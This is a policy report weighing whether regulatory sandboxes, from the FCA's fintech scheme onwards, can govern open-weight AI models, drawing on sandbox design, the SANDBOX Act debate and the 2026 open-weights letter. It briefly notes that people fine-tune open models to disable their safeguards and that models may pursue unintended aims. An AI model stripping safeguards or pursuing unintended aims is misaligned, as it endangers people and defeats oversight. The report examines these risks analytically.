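# Can regulatory sandboxes govern open AI models without becoming loopholes?

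## What a regulatory sandbox is and what publishing model weights means

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator supervises the limited testing of a new product, often with some relief from the rules that would otherwise apply. A firm applies, agrees a plan, and tests the product on a small number of real customers for a few months. It then complies with the rules in full, obtains a lasting change in them, or stops. The name comes from software, where programmers run untested code in an enclosed environment so that a fault cannot damage the system around it. Financial regulators borrowed the word, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025). Whether a sandbox can govern open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify, depends on what the sandbox controls and what a developer gives up by publishing a model.

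### The British model

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. The idea came from *FinTech Futures*, a March 2015 review of financial technology by the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser. It proposed that regulators pilot new financial products much as they oversee clinical trials, with ethical approval, an agreed protocol, a provisional licence and close supervision. The Chancellor adopted the proposal in that month's Budget and asked the FCA to carry it out, according to the government case study *Science advice driving innovation* (2025).

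Offering financial services without authorisation is a criminal offence in the UK, as Ferguson (2016) noted when presenting the sandbox plan for the FCA, so a start-up had to pay for a licence before it could find out whether anyone wanted its product. Firms that already held a licence could launch, but could not tell whether the regulator would later punish them for it. To address these problems, the FCA promised a space for testing "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences" in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the feasibility study behind the programme.

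Firms must apply to enter the FCA's sandbox. The FCA considers whether the product falls within its remit, whether it is new, whether consumers would benefit, whether the firm needs a sandbox, and whether it is ready to test. Factors that count against an applicant include a product that helps people get around regulatory or tax obligations and a business that easily fits the existing rules. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes an initial review of two to three weeks, after which a panel of senior staff aims to decide within eight to twelve weeks. Applicants cannot appeal. The FCA accepted 50 of the first 146 applicants.

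A firm accepted into the sandbox gets a case officer, and they write a test plan together that sets out what the test should find out, how to measure it, what the firm will report and how it will protect customers. In 2015 the FCA considered requiring informed consent, as in a drug trial, leaving customers with the ordinary rights of anyone who buys a financial product, or making firms repay every loss out of capital they could show they held. It preferred to decide case by case. One early participant promised to sell customers' houses within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover the promise. Most firms testing automated financial advice had to have a qualified adviser check the output.

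The plan also sets the test's limits. Tests normally last about six months and involve few customers. A start-up usually receives a restricted authorisation, a licence to carry out only the activities in the plan, up to the volumes it specifies. These caps protect the people taking part, and the FCA also wanted them to keep tests too small to endanger the financial system.

Relief is any way the sandbox eases regulation for a participant. Restricted authorisation is one form, since it reduces the entry requirements to suit the test, and it was the most-used tool of the first year, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). The FCA can also give a firm individual guidance on how it interprets a particular rule, and it will not act against a firm that follows that guidance. It can waive or modify one of its own rules if the rule is unduly burdensome or does not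 serve its purpose in that case, provided the waiver does not harm the FCA's objectives. It cannot waive national or international law. Where neither guidance nor a waiver will do, it can issue a "no enforcement action" letter, which promises not to discipline the firm over the test. The FCA's current page for firms, *Regulatory Sandbox*, says that the sandbox is "not regulatory exempt" and that the letter does not change the firm's liabilities to its customers.

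During the test, the firm reports as agreed and the case officer monitors it. In its 2015 plan, the FCA thought it should keep the power to close a trial. It also requires every firm to prepare an exit plan so that the test can end at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm in the first year used its plan after too few customers signed up.

In the last stage, exit, the firm writes a final report on what it found and decides whether to launch. If it holds a restricted authorisation, it must apply to have the restrictions lifted, and until the FCA agrees, it may do only what the test allowed.

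Sandboxes spread quickly. The law professor Allen writes in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a sceptical review of their first ten years, that more than 50 countries have introduced financial sandboxes and that regulators have tried the model on subjects as different as self-driving vehicles and the practice of law. In January 2025 the Datasphere Initiative counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology, 31 of them national programmes aimed at AI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join a shared one.

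### Waiving rules, withholding penalties, giving advice

These programmes are all called regulatory sandboxes, but their designs differ, mainly in how the law treats a participant who does something the ordinary rules forbid.

In a sandbox that waives rules, that participant has broken no law. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, runs one. A firm submits a notice and may test under an exemption once ASIC confirms that the notice meets minimum requirements. The exemption sets fixed limits instead of relying on a negotiated plan. For certain services, a firm may handle up to A$10,000 per retail client, and its total exposure to all clients may not exceed A$5 million. The US state of Utah runs a similar sandbox for AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from state rules for up to two years while the company pilots a product, according to *Balancing Innovation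 and Oversight*, a survey of AI sandboxes by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

Other sandboxes, including the FCA's no-action letters and the EU's scheme, keep the rule in force but withhold the penalty. The AI Act shields participants who act in good faith from its administrative fines, but Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, concludes that the Act's relevant duties still bind them, because the text removes only the fine. Consumer, data-protection and product-safety law also still apply, and the authorities responsible for them can still act. Utah combines the two approaches, since its office can also cap fines or give a company time to fix a violation.

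The other sandboxes only advise and supervise. Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, offers selected projects free workshops on privacy law, as set out in its *Guidance on the GDPR in innovation projects*. Its French counterpart picks a theme each year and advises a handful of projects on it. Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox brings together model developers, companies that deploy models and outside testers to work out common tests. These programmes resemble an innovation office, a regulator's service that advises new firms without relaxing any rules. They differ mainly in giving chosen projects sustained attention.

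Regulators have long disagreed about whether a sandbox should relax rules. In Ahern's view, waivers make sense where a government is still working out what its rules should be and wants to learn from the experiment. Where a purpose-built law already exists, as in the EU, the sandbox has the narrower task of helping firms comply with it. Firms may then see little reason to join, since they open themselves to the regulator's scrutiny and get no exemption in return.

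### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples it is shown. The weights determine how the model treats each part of its input, and anyone who has them, along with suitable hardware and software, can run the model without its developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones. Open source traditionally means that the code and data are public as well, while many "open" AI releases contain the weights and little else. Outsiders can use and alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

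A developer who does not publish the weights usually sells hosted access. The model stays on the company's servers, and users send requests through a website or an API, which lets other programs call the model. The host can monitor use, slow down or cut off a customer, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards quickly, or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these as controls that are lost when the weights are published. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes one intermediate option, gated release, in which only approved users or researchers receive access.

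Publishing a model's weights means making them available for public download. This lets a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending records to a supplier, lets researchers inspect the models they study, and makes small companies less dependent on a few large ones. The best open models are also less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which identifies Chinese developers as especially important suppliers of open models. Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all published weights.

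Many of the benefits come from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new examples. It costs far less than training from scratch, and it can teach a model a neglected language or a specialist task. But it can also weaken the developer's safeguards. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training by accident, and standard tests often missed the damage.

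### Why publication strains the design

A sandbox can reasonably relax a rule, or let an unproven product reach the public, because the test is small and the regulator can stop it. Every part of the FCA's scheme helps keep the test small or makes it possible to stop. The volume cap limits how many people an error can reach, while the exit plan and the power to close a trial keep the error from continuing. Clinical trials work the same way, since doctors can stop giving the drug.

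Publishing a model's weights removes both the power to limit a test and the power to end it. No one can hold a public download to 500 customers or six months, or switch the model off when the test ends. A developer can take the file down, but copies remain on other sites and private machines, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that they cannot all be withdrawn. The developer also cannot make users install a corrected version. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a waiver protects a company only within the jurisdiction that grants it, whereas people in other countries can download published weights.

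If a model stayed on the developer's servers throughout the test and its weights were published only on exit, the regulator would keep its cap and its power to shut the model off while the sandbox lasted. But the test results would apply only in part to the published model. Firms in the FCA's sandbox sell much the same product after exit as before, under the same management and with a fuller licence. When a model is released for public download, the host's monitoring and controls no longer apply, and strangers can retrain it.

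### Three checks for a loophole

In this report, a sandbox is a loophole if it lets a firm avoid a rule's protection for longer, on a larger scale or in more places than the test needs. Relief from a rule does not by itself make a sandbox a loophole. If a start-up tests a payment app on 200 consenting customers under a reduced licence, for example, the relief is what makes the test possible.

One criterion is whether relief ends with the test, which is easy to verify on paper. The FCA's no-action letters expire with the test, and its restricted authorisations stay restricted until the regulator changes them. A temporary waiver that officials keep renewing would fail this criterion. In practice, a waiver that let a developer publish model weights would also fail, because copies would keep circulating even if the legal relief ended on schedule.

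Regulatory arbitrage is the choice of a place, legal form or programme to escape a rule that would otherwise apply, and a firm might enter a sandbox for this reason. Motive is hard to observe, so regulators look for signs of it. The FCA's question about whether a firm needs the sandbox partly serves this purpose. In 2015 the FCA considered exempting sandbox firms from authorisation altogether, and listed among the drawbacks that some firms might exploit the exemption to carry on unauthorised business. EU law ruled the option out in any case. Ahern sees a newer form of arbitrage in the AI Act, under which member states run separate sandboxes and may interpret the same law differently, so a developer could choose the most accommodating one.

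The third check is whether people mistake admission for approval. A firm may be exempt from no rule and still weaken the protection, because customers or investors take its place in the programme as proof that the product is safe. Critics of financial sandboxes call this risk-washing. The FCA tells applicants not to come "seeking endorsement", and the EU's exit report does not count as proof of compliance with the AI Act, although the authorities who assess a product afterwards must take it positively into account. Admission and approval are still easily confused. By one account that Ahern quotes, Luxembourg's planned sandbox will give no certificate but will provide "an assurance of compliance". Because this check depends on what outsiders believe, it applies even to advice-only sandboxes, which grant no relief from the rules. For an open-weight model, the outsiders include every developer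 who later builds on the download, most of whom will never have dealt with the regulator and may know only that the model was once in its sandbox.

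## Four views on sandboxes for open models

The four views below come from two separate debates. For a decade, lawyers and legislators have disagreed about whether regulators should relax rules for firms testing products in a sandbox, mostly with financial products in mind. Technology companies and safety researchers disagree about whether developers should be free to publish model weights, and they seldom mention sandboxes. Nobody developed these views to address sandboxes and open models together, and a person can consistently hold more than one.

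### Relax rules so that firms can test

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the US Senate's commerce committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let AI companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for waivers of federal rules. The waivers could last up to ten years in total, according to Legisletter's bill summary, *S. 2750*. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted in its entry *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*.

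Cruz's case for a sandbox, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, begins with competition with China. He argues that whichever country leads in AI will build its values into the technology, and that old or inflexible federal rules slow American developers down. A sandbox would let them test and launch products while the government kept safeguards against fraud and risks to health and public safety. Congress would receive regular reports on how often agencies waived or modified rules, and could use them to decide which rules to change. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council support the bill.

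Lawfare gives examples of rules that business groups want to relax. The Chamber of Commerce named lenders' duty to explain why they rejected a credit application, which is hard to meet with a model that nobody fully understands. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wants the Federal Reserve to exclude generative AI from 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed to transport rules that assume a human operates the vehicle. Lawfare also observes that many of Cruz's public arguments would justify deregulating AI in general. The government can repeal an outdated rule for everybody, so the case for a sandbox has to rest on what a supervised test adds.

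The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe made that case in a 2023 essay that Allen quotes at length before rejecting it. A new firm that cannot tell whether its product is lawful takes longer to reach the market, and a sandbox reduces that uncertainty. A regulator can also adjust the conditions of a sandbox much sooner than a parliament can amend a statute. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU was still negotiating the text when Ringe wrote. Ringe adds that a controlled test lets a regulator find and reduce risks to consumers, and that firms and regulators who work together come to trust each other and write better rules.

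Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a think tank that favours limited government, values sandboxes almost entirely for what regulators can learn from them. *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024) describes a cycle in which regulators watch firms directly, see how a rule affects businesses and consumers, and revise it step by step. He thinks Cruz's bill is badly designed for this kind of learning. In *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, Nabil (2025) objects that the bill defines its purpose as jobs and growth and contains no workable way of turning results into general reform. OSTP has neither enforcement powers nor the expertise of a body such as the Food and Drug Administration, yet its director could overrule such bodies on appeal. The bill also sets no clear criteria for admission, which favours firms with political connections. Firms outside the sandbox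 would still have to obey rules that their competitors inside it could ignore.

Nabil would let each sector's regulator run its own sandbox and grant relief only where a particular rule materially impedes a test. Tests would last one to two years, with a few months' leeway. The regulator would publish its criteria and findings, and any resulting reform would apply to every firm in the same position.

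Cruz would see it as a failure if federal rules kept American developers from testing and the United States lost its lead. Nabil would consider a sandbox a failure if the rules did not change and a few firms gained an advantage. He also criticises programmes that almost nobody joins, which he says happened with most state sandboxes for financial technology.

For an open-weight model, this argument applies only before publication, when a small developer could get advice and resolve legal doubts while testing a hosted version. Ringe's claim about consumer protection assumes a controlled environment.

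### Keep the protections and drop the sandbox

Hilary Allen thinks supporters of sandboxes ask how to design one before asking whether it is appropriate at all. When a regulator relaxes a rule, the public loses a protection, and Allen doubts that it will get the expected benefits in return, which are useful products and, later, better rules.

A policy of promoting innovation benefits firms first, and the public may not benefit afterwards. According to Allen, some financial technology companies make money mainly because they escape rules that their competitors follow. AI companies also need little help. Allen cites the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who argue that loosening regulation makes most sense in fields where few people are trying anything new. Investors have invested heavily in AI, especially in the United States, where sandboxes are rare.

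Allen doubts how much regulators can learn from sandboxes, because firms choose whether to enter them. A regulator learns nothing there about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law, or about firms that insist the law does not cover them. It could often learn the same things by talking to start-ups through an innovation office, without relaxing any rules. Sandboxes also affect regulators' judgement, because officials want the firms they pick to succeed and may depend on those firms to explain their technology. Officials may also hesitate to share what they know with agencies that are running rival trials. Regulatory capture, in which officials come to put an industry's interests ahead of the public's, can happen anywhere, but Allen thinks a sandbox makes it more likely.

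Ending the test is also difficult, because a firm that has built up customers and staff is politically hard to shut down. Officials are therefore tempted to make temporary relief permanent. Allen gives the example of a group of Canadian cryptocurrency platforms.

Allen also disputes the claim that law cannot keep pace with technology. Regulators can choose to apply existing law to a technology before it has matured. Innovators also don't need perfect legal certainty. American regulators and courts have refused to set a clear-cut rule for when a stake in a limited liability company counts as a security, yet new businesses still prefer that legal form to any other. Where entry is too expensive, a regulator can offer the whole industry lighter licensing in proportion to risk.

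In early 2025, Allen argued that generative AI was too inaccurate, and had too few good business uses, to deserve special treatment. That argument has dated, because AI models have since become far more capable. Allen's points about capture, selection and exit do not depend on it, since a firm with a very useful product can still have too much influence over its regulator.

In *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services, Fintech, and AI*, a fact sheet for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry opposes both financial and AI sandboxes and urges Congress to reject two bills, including the Digital Market Clarity Act. Skerry relies almost entirely on Allen but goes further than Allen in writing that there is evidence that firms never really leave a sandbox. That evidence is the Canadian case. J.B. Branch, also of Public Citizen, said Cruz's bill would give companies "hall passes" from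 safety rules and treat Americans as test subjects.

Opposition has grown since. In August 2026, civil rights, labour and consumer groups asked the Senate to remove the AI sandbox from the CLARITY Act, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). A month later, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress described Cruz's bill as an unprecedented mechanism for federal deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation, in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. The American Federation of Teachers, Americans for Financial Reform and the American Bird Conservancy were among the signers of an earlier letter against the bill, published by the screenwriters' union WGA West, who want Congress to empower expert agencies to deal with harms from AI. Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, argues that a White House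 office with nearly limitless power to exempt individual companies would use it to hand out political favours.

Nabil has almost the same worry about favouritism, although he writes from the other side of American politics. He thinks published criteria and tight limits would solve the problem. Allen agrees that careful design helps but doesn't think it removes the problem.

These critics would call a sandbox a failure if it exposed people to harm that the ordinary rule would have prevented, or if its exemptions became permanent. Allen would also call it a failure if nothing showed that the public was better off, even if its firms raised money and launched products. Allen's argument does not depend on whether a developer publishes its weights, but publishing them strengthens the point about exit, because a regulator can close an established firm, even if it hesitates to, while nobody can withdraw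 a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Demonstrate safety before publishing

Özcan and colleagues start from that loss of control in *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Because open-weight models come with "no undo button", the paper proposes a tiered approach in which developers earn greater openness by demonstrating greater safety before release.

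Özcan and colleagues anticipate the objection that nobody has yet used an open model to cause a catastrophe. They reply that we can infer little from this, because capabilities are rising quickly and nobody systematically checks models for dangerous capabilities before release. The world might learn that a model had crossed a threshold only when somebody misused it, and by then its weights would have spread widely.

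They also argue that leaving the decision to each developer produces inconsistent results. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Shortly afterwards DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published an update to its open-weight model R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined capability benchmarks. One company can therefore restrict a model on safety grounds while another gives away a model of similar general ability. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks do not measure the risks Anthropic had in mind, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model that year, citing safety. Özcan and colleagues welcome the precedent, but note that the company was following its own framework with no outside check.

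The report proposes different requirements for different models. In July 2025, some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others. The report's concern is with systems near the frontier of capability, rather than tiny models that run on a laptop. For those advanced systems, government AI safety institutes would develop risk thresholds and publish their testing methods. The report points to the UK AI Security Institute's work on safety cases, in which a developer sets out precise claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. It also recommends that the EU make sure closed models do not face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones escape it.

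Much depends on what counts as a demonstration. Since other people can fine-tune a published model, the tests have to estimate what a determined stranger could turn it into. No advanced model will pass if the standard is close to certainty, but passing a low standard means little and may falsely reassure people.

Özcan and colleagues would consider it a failure if a model's dangerous ability came to light only after publication. They would also regret rules so blunt that safe models stayed closed, since they value open models for research and for access in poorer countries. They want a release gate, a test that a model must pass before its developer may publish the weights. A sandbox could be a useful place to run such tests, but its relief from rules would be irrelevant to them because the requirement they want mostly does not exist yet.

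### Leave publication free

Nvidia, Microsoft and many other technology companies argued the opposite in July 2026, during a dispute over Chinese models. That month the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that K3 approached the performance of the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese open-weight developers. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have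 barred American companies from using their models without a licence.

The companies responded with an open letter on 24 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the group. According to Lichtenberg (2026), the letter had 25 signatories when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the full text and a list of signatories, which had passed 270 names by 3 August and included Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

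The signatories first argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on a published model without training their own. They can use a small, cheap model for routine work and save expensive frontier models for hard problems. The signatories also expect more competition among developers and among firms that sell cloud computing, chips and applications. Customers would gain control over their data and their choice of supplier.

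They also claim that openness can make AI safer. Outside researchers can examine a published model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders never detect. If a few closed models run everything, each is a single point of failure. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models. The letter cites the precedent of open-source software, which started as a challenge to companies that kept their code private and now runs most of the internet.

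The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". On distillation, they want the government to pursue unlawful extraction from closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures and leave the technique itself alone. They say much less about other kinds of harm, and do not explain who should be held responsible if somebody removes a model's safeguards and uses it to defraud people. They mainly want the government to provide support, such as computing power for researchers and shared evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

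The comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks. When someone publishes a fix for a flaw in an open-source program, users install it because the flaw endangers them. If a model's flaw is that it will help attackers, they have every reason to keep the old copy. Outside scrutiny is still valuable because it warns honest users and helps developers build the next model more carefully, but it cannot fix copies held by people who want to keep the flaw.

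Commercial interest explains some of the support. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models. But Google and OpenAI also signed, even though they make much of their AI money from closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described this as leaving Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on. The campaign continued in December 2026, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and cited lower costs across industries, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

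The signatories would consider it a failure if early restrictions stifled competition, drove development overseas and left AI in the hands of a few providers. Their letter contains nothing about sandboxes. An optional sandbox that gave developers advice and testing tools would be consistent with the letter's requests, but requiring developers to go through one before publishing would be the kind of restriction the signatories warn against.

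### What Amodei wrote

Anthropic, which sells hosted access to its Claude models, was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

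Amodei's larger fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or to repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the worst model might be trained in secret and given only to an army. His lesser fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open models potentially carry more of this second kind of risk than closed ones, because guardrails are very hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using open models would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American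 businesses.

He wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation. He also supports mandatory pre-release tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He praises industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Testing would have to be global to work, so China's government would have to take part. He thinks that may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

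Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also agrees that targeted legal and commercial measures are the right response to distillation. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle these questions, including whether open models add risk at all and whether developers can reduce it.

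His post does not mention sandboxes. Like Özcan and colleagues, he wants evidence before release, but he would require it of closed models on the same terms, and he does not describe openness as something a developer has to earn. The main text of the post also does not explain what should happen to an open model that does badly in the tests, which determines whether the testing requirement is a release gate.

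David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticises mandatory testing. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture" by using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, so that start-ups and open models drop out. Sacks has also mocked mandatory testing as a DMV for AI, after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Like Sacks, Allen worries about firms that shape their own regulation, but Allen concludes that the rules should stay in force, while Sacks wants fewer of them.

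The camps also overlap. OpenAI signed the letter, yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Congress that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment, provided the government chose the right version, according to reporters' notes in thezvi, *AI #179 Part 2*. In the same conversation, he called open source an important part of the ecosystem. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

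The US government has not imposed the ban that set off the argument. As of mid-October 2026, it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), which describes a narrower response that includes limits on government purchasing.

### The questions that divide them

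Nabil and Allen disagree about learning, but the same evidence could persuade either of them. It would show whether regulators learned things in a supervised test that they could not have learned by talking to firms, and whether they then changed a rule for everyone. The signatories of the July letter would instead look for learning among the thousands of people who examine a model after its release.

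The disagreement about harm is partly about timing. A financial regulator counts losses among the customers in a test and can stop the test when they mount. Özcan and colleagues worry about rare but very large harms that would occur after a model is published, to people who never used it. The signatories want to see harm demonstrated before governments respond. Waiting is sensible if the first incidents are small enough to learn from, but otherwise reckless.

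Supporters and opponents of sandboxes both worry that firms could use them to escape rules. They disagree about whether written limits, such as a two-year cap and published criteria, will still be enforced once a firm has customers and political allies.

Nobody in the debate claims that a developer can recall published weights. The dispute is over which other measures still work after publication. Amodei thinks guardrails mostly stop working, while the signatories expect a community of researchers to supply new ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

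Whether sandboxes legally fit open models gets too little attention. A sandbox that offers relief needs a rule to relax, and the rules that business groups want relaxed apply to lenders, banks and vehicle makers. They do not stop anyone from publishing model weights. A waiver might help a bank that wanted to use an open model, but it would not help the developer who published it. A release gate would create a rule for developers, but in the United States it would raise a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections either way.

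Finally, a national programme may have little reach. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. The signatories see foreign competition as a reason not to restrict American developers. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it does not cede the field to China. Amodei would restrict China's access to chips while trying to bring its government into a common testing system.

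## What did sandboxes teach regulators and give firms?

We now have evidence on Nabil and Allen's disagreement about learning from ten years of financial sandboxes and from related programmes that British and American health regulators have tried for medical software. The evidence is clearer on what firms gained than on what regulators learned, partly because investment is easier to measure than learning.

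### Firms raised more money

The most thorough study is a 2020 working paper by the economists Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, who also summarised it in a column for the economics website VoxEU. They collected data on how much capital UK financial technology firms raised between early 2014 and mid-2019, who invested, and each firm's age, size, industry, location and chief executive.

The economists compared each firm in the sandbox with firms that entered later. The FCA ran two test periods a year and admitted a group of firms, or cohort, to each, so at any date some firms had already entered while others, which would also pass the FCA's screening, had not. If the two groups would otherwise have raised money at a similar pace, any difference between them is the effect of getting in. A before-and-after comparison would mislead, because young firms often raise more money as they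 grow. Comparing sandbox firms with other start-ups would not work well either, since the FCA picks firms that have new products and are ready to test them, and investors might have liked those firms anyway.

In the working paper, firms raised on average 15% more capital, or about $700,000, over the eight quarters after entering a sandbox than firms that entered later. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about half, from 6.1% to 9.2%, so even after entry firms on average raised nothing in about nine quarters out of ten. The increase was strongest in the first year and levelled off after two.

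The comparison does not remove every difference between early and late entrants, because firms decide when to apply and the FCA expects them to be ready to test. A start-up may well become ready just as it starts looking for investors, in which case some of the increase would have happened without the sandbox.

The economists attribute the effect to better information and lower regulatory costs. Smaller and younger firms, which outsiders find hardest to judge, gained most. After entering the sandbox, firms attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from outside the UK. Firms whose chief executive had a legal background gained less, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the case officers' advice.

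The study's final version, published in 2024, includes a caveat, quoted by Allen, that "selection into the sandbox could serve as a stamp of approval". Most of the study's results would also fit this explanation. A foreign investor who knows little about a British start-up, for example, might well rely on the FCA's choice. The result for chief executives with legal backgrounds counts slightly against it, but investors may worry less about regulation when a lawyer runs the firm. If the stamp explains much of the effect, some of the money went to firms because investors took admission as an endorsement, which the FCA tells applicants not to seek.

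The 2024 paper also examined patents and firms' survival, and concluded that sandboxes help young firms raise capital and innovate. It does not claim that sandboxes leave society better off. Sandboxes often cost public money, and helping firms raise capital is only one aim alongside consumer welfare and financial stability. The comparison with later entrants also leaves out the firms that the FCA turned away, which may have lost some of the investment that sandbox firms gained. Allen describes this as a concern about regulators "picking winners".

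The FCA's own figures are weaker evidence because they have no comparison group. In its 2017 review of the first year, the FCA reported that 75% of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch. At least 40% of them received investment during or after the test, but nobody knows how many would have received it anyway. About a third of the firms that tested changed their business model substantially before launching, which is better evidence that firms learned from the tests. Nine of the 50 firms accepted across the first two cohorts never tested, some because they could not find the partners they needed.

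In a survey described in Deloitte's *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018), sandbox firms broadly supported the programme but wanted more clarity about exit. Preliminary research by the FCA (2026) found that around 71% of past participants were still active in September 2026. The FCA is still checking whether they continue to offer the products they tested. It gives no survival rate for similar firms outside the sandbox, so it is hard to tell whether 71% is high.

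### What the FCA found in its first year

The 2017 review also describes what the FCA itself learned, much of it about practical obstacles. The most popular technology, used by 17 firms, was the distributed ledger, the kind of shared database that underlies cryptocurrencies. One of them sent money from Britain to South Africa by converting pounds into a digital currency and then into rand. Every transfer took less than an hour, at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative. The FCA also saw obstacles to such services, including swings in the digital currency's value, transaction fees and a shortage of exchanges.

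Several firms could not open a bank account, and a few had to change their tests as a result. The FCA already knew that banks were turning away whole categories of customer, but the sandbox let it see inconsistent decisions within the same bank and what looked like blanket refusals.

The FCA's own rules were another obstacle. Even for a small test, start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance or run trading venues had to meet entry requirements designed for full-sized businesses, such as a large amount of starting capital, and many could not. The FCA suggested that the would-be insurers act as intermediaries and let an established insurer carry the risk.

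Supporters of sandboxes hope for findings like this last one, which show a regulator where its own requirements prevent a test. But the review does not name a rule that the FCA changed because of it. The FCA wrote that it would use what it had learned in its policymaking and supervision, and invited firms in this position to talk to it before applying. It also acknowledged that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about competition, the programme's main purpose.

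### Most questions did not need a live test

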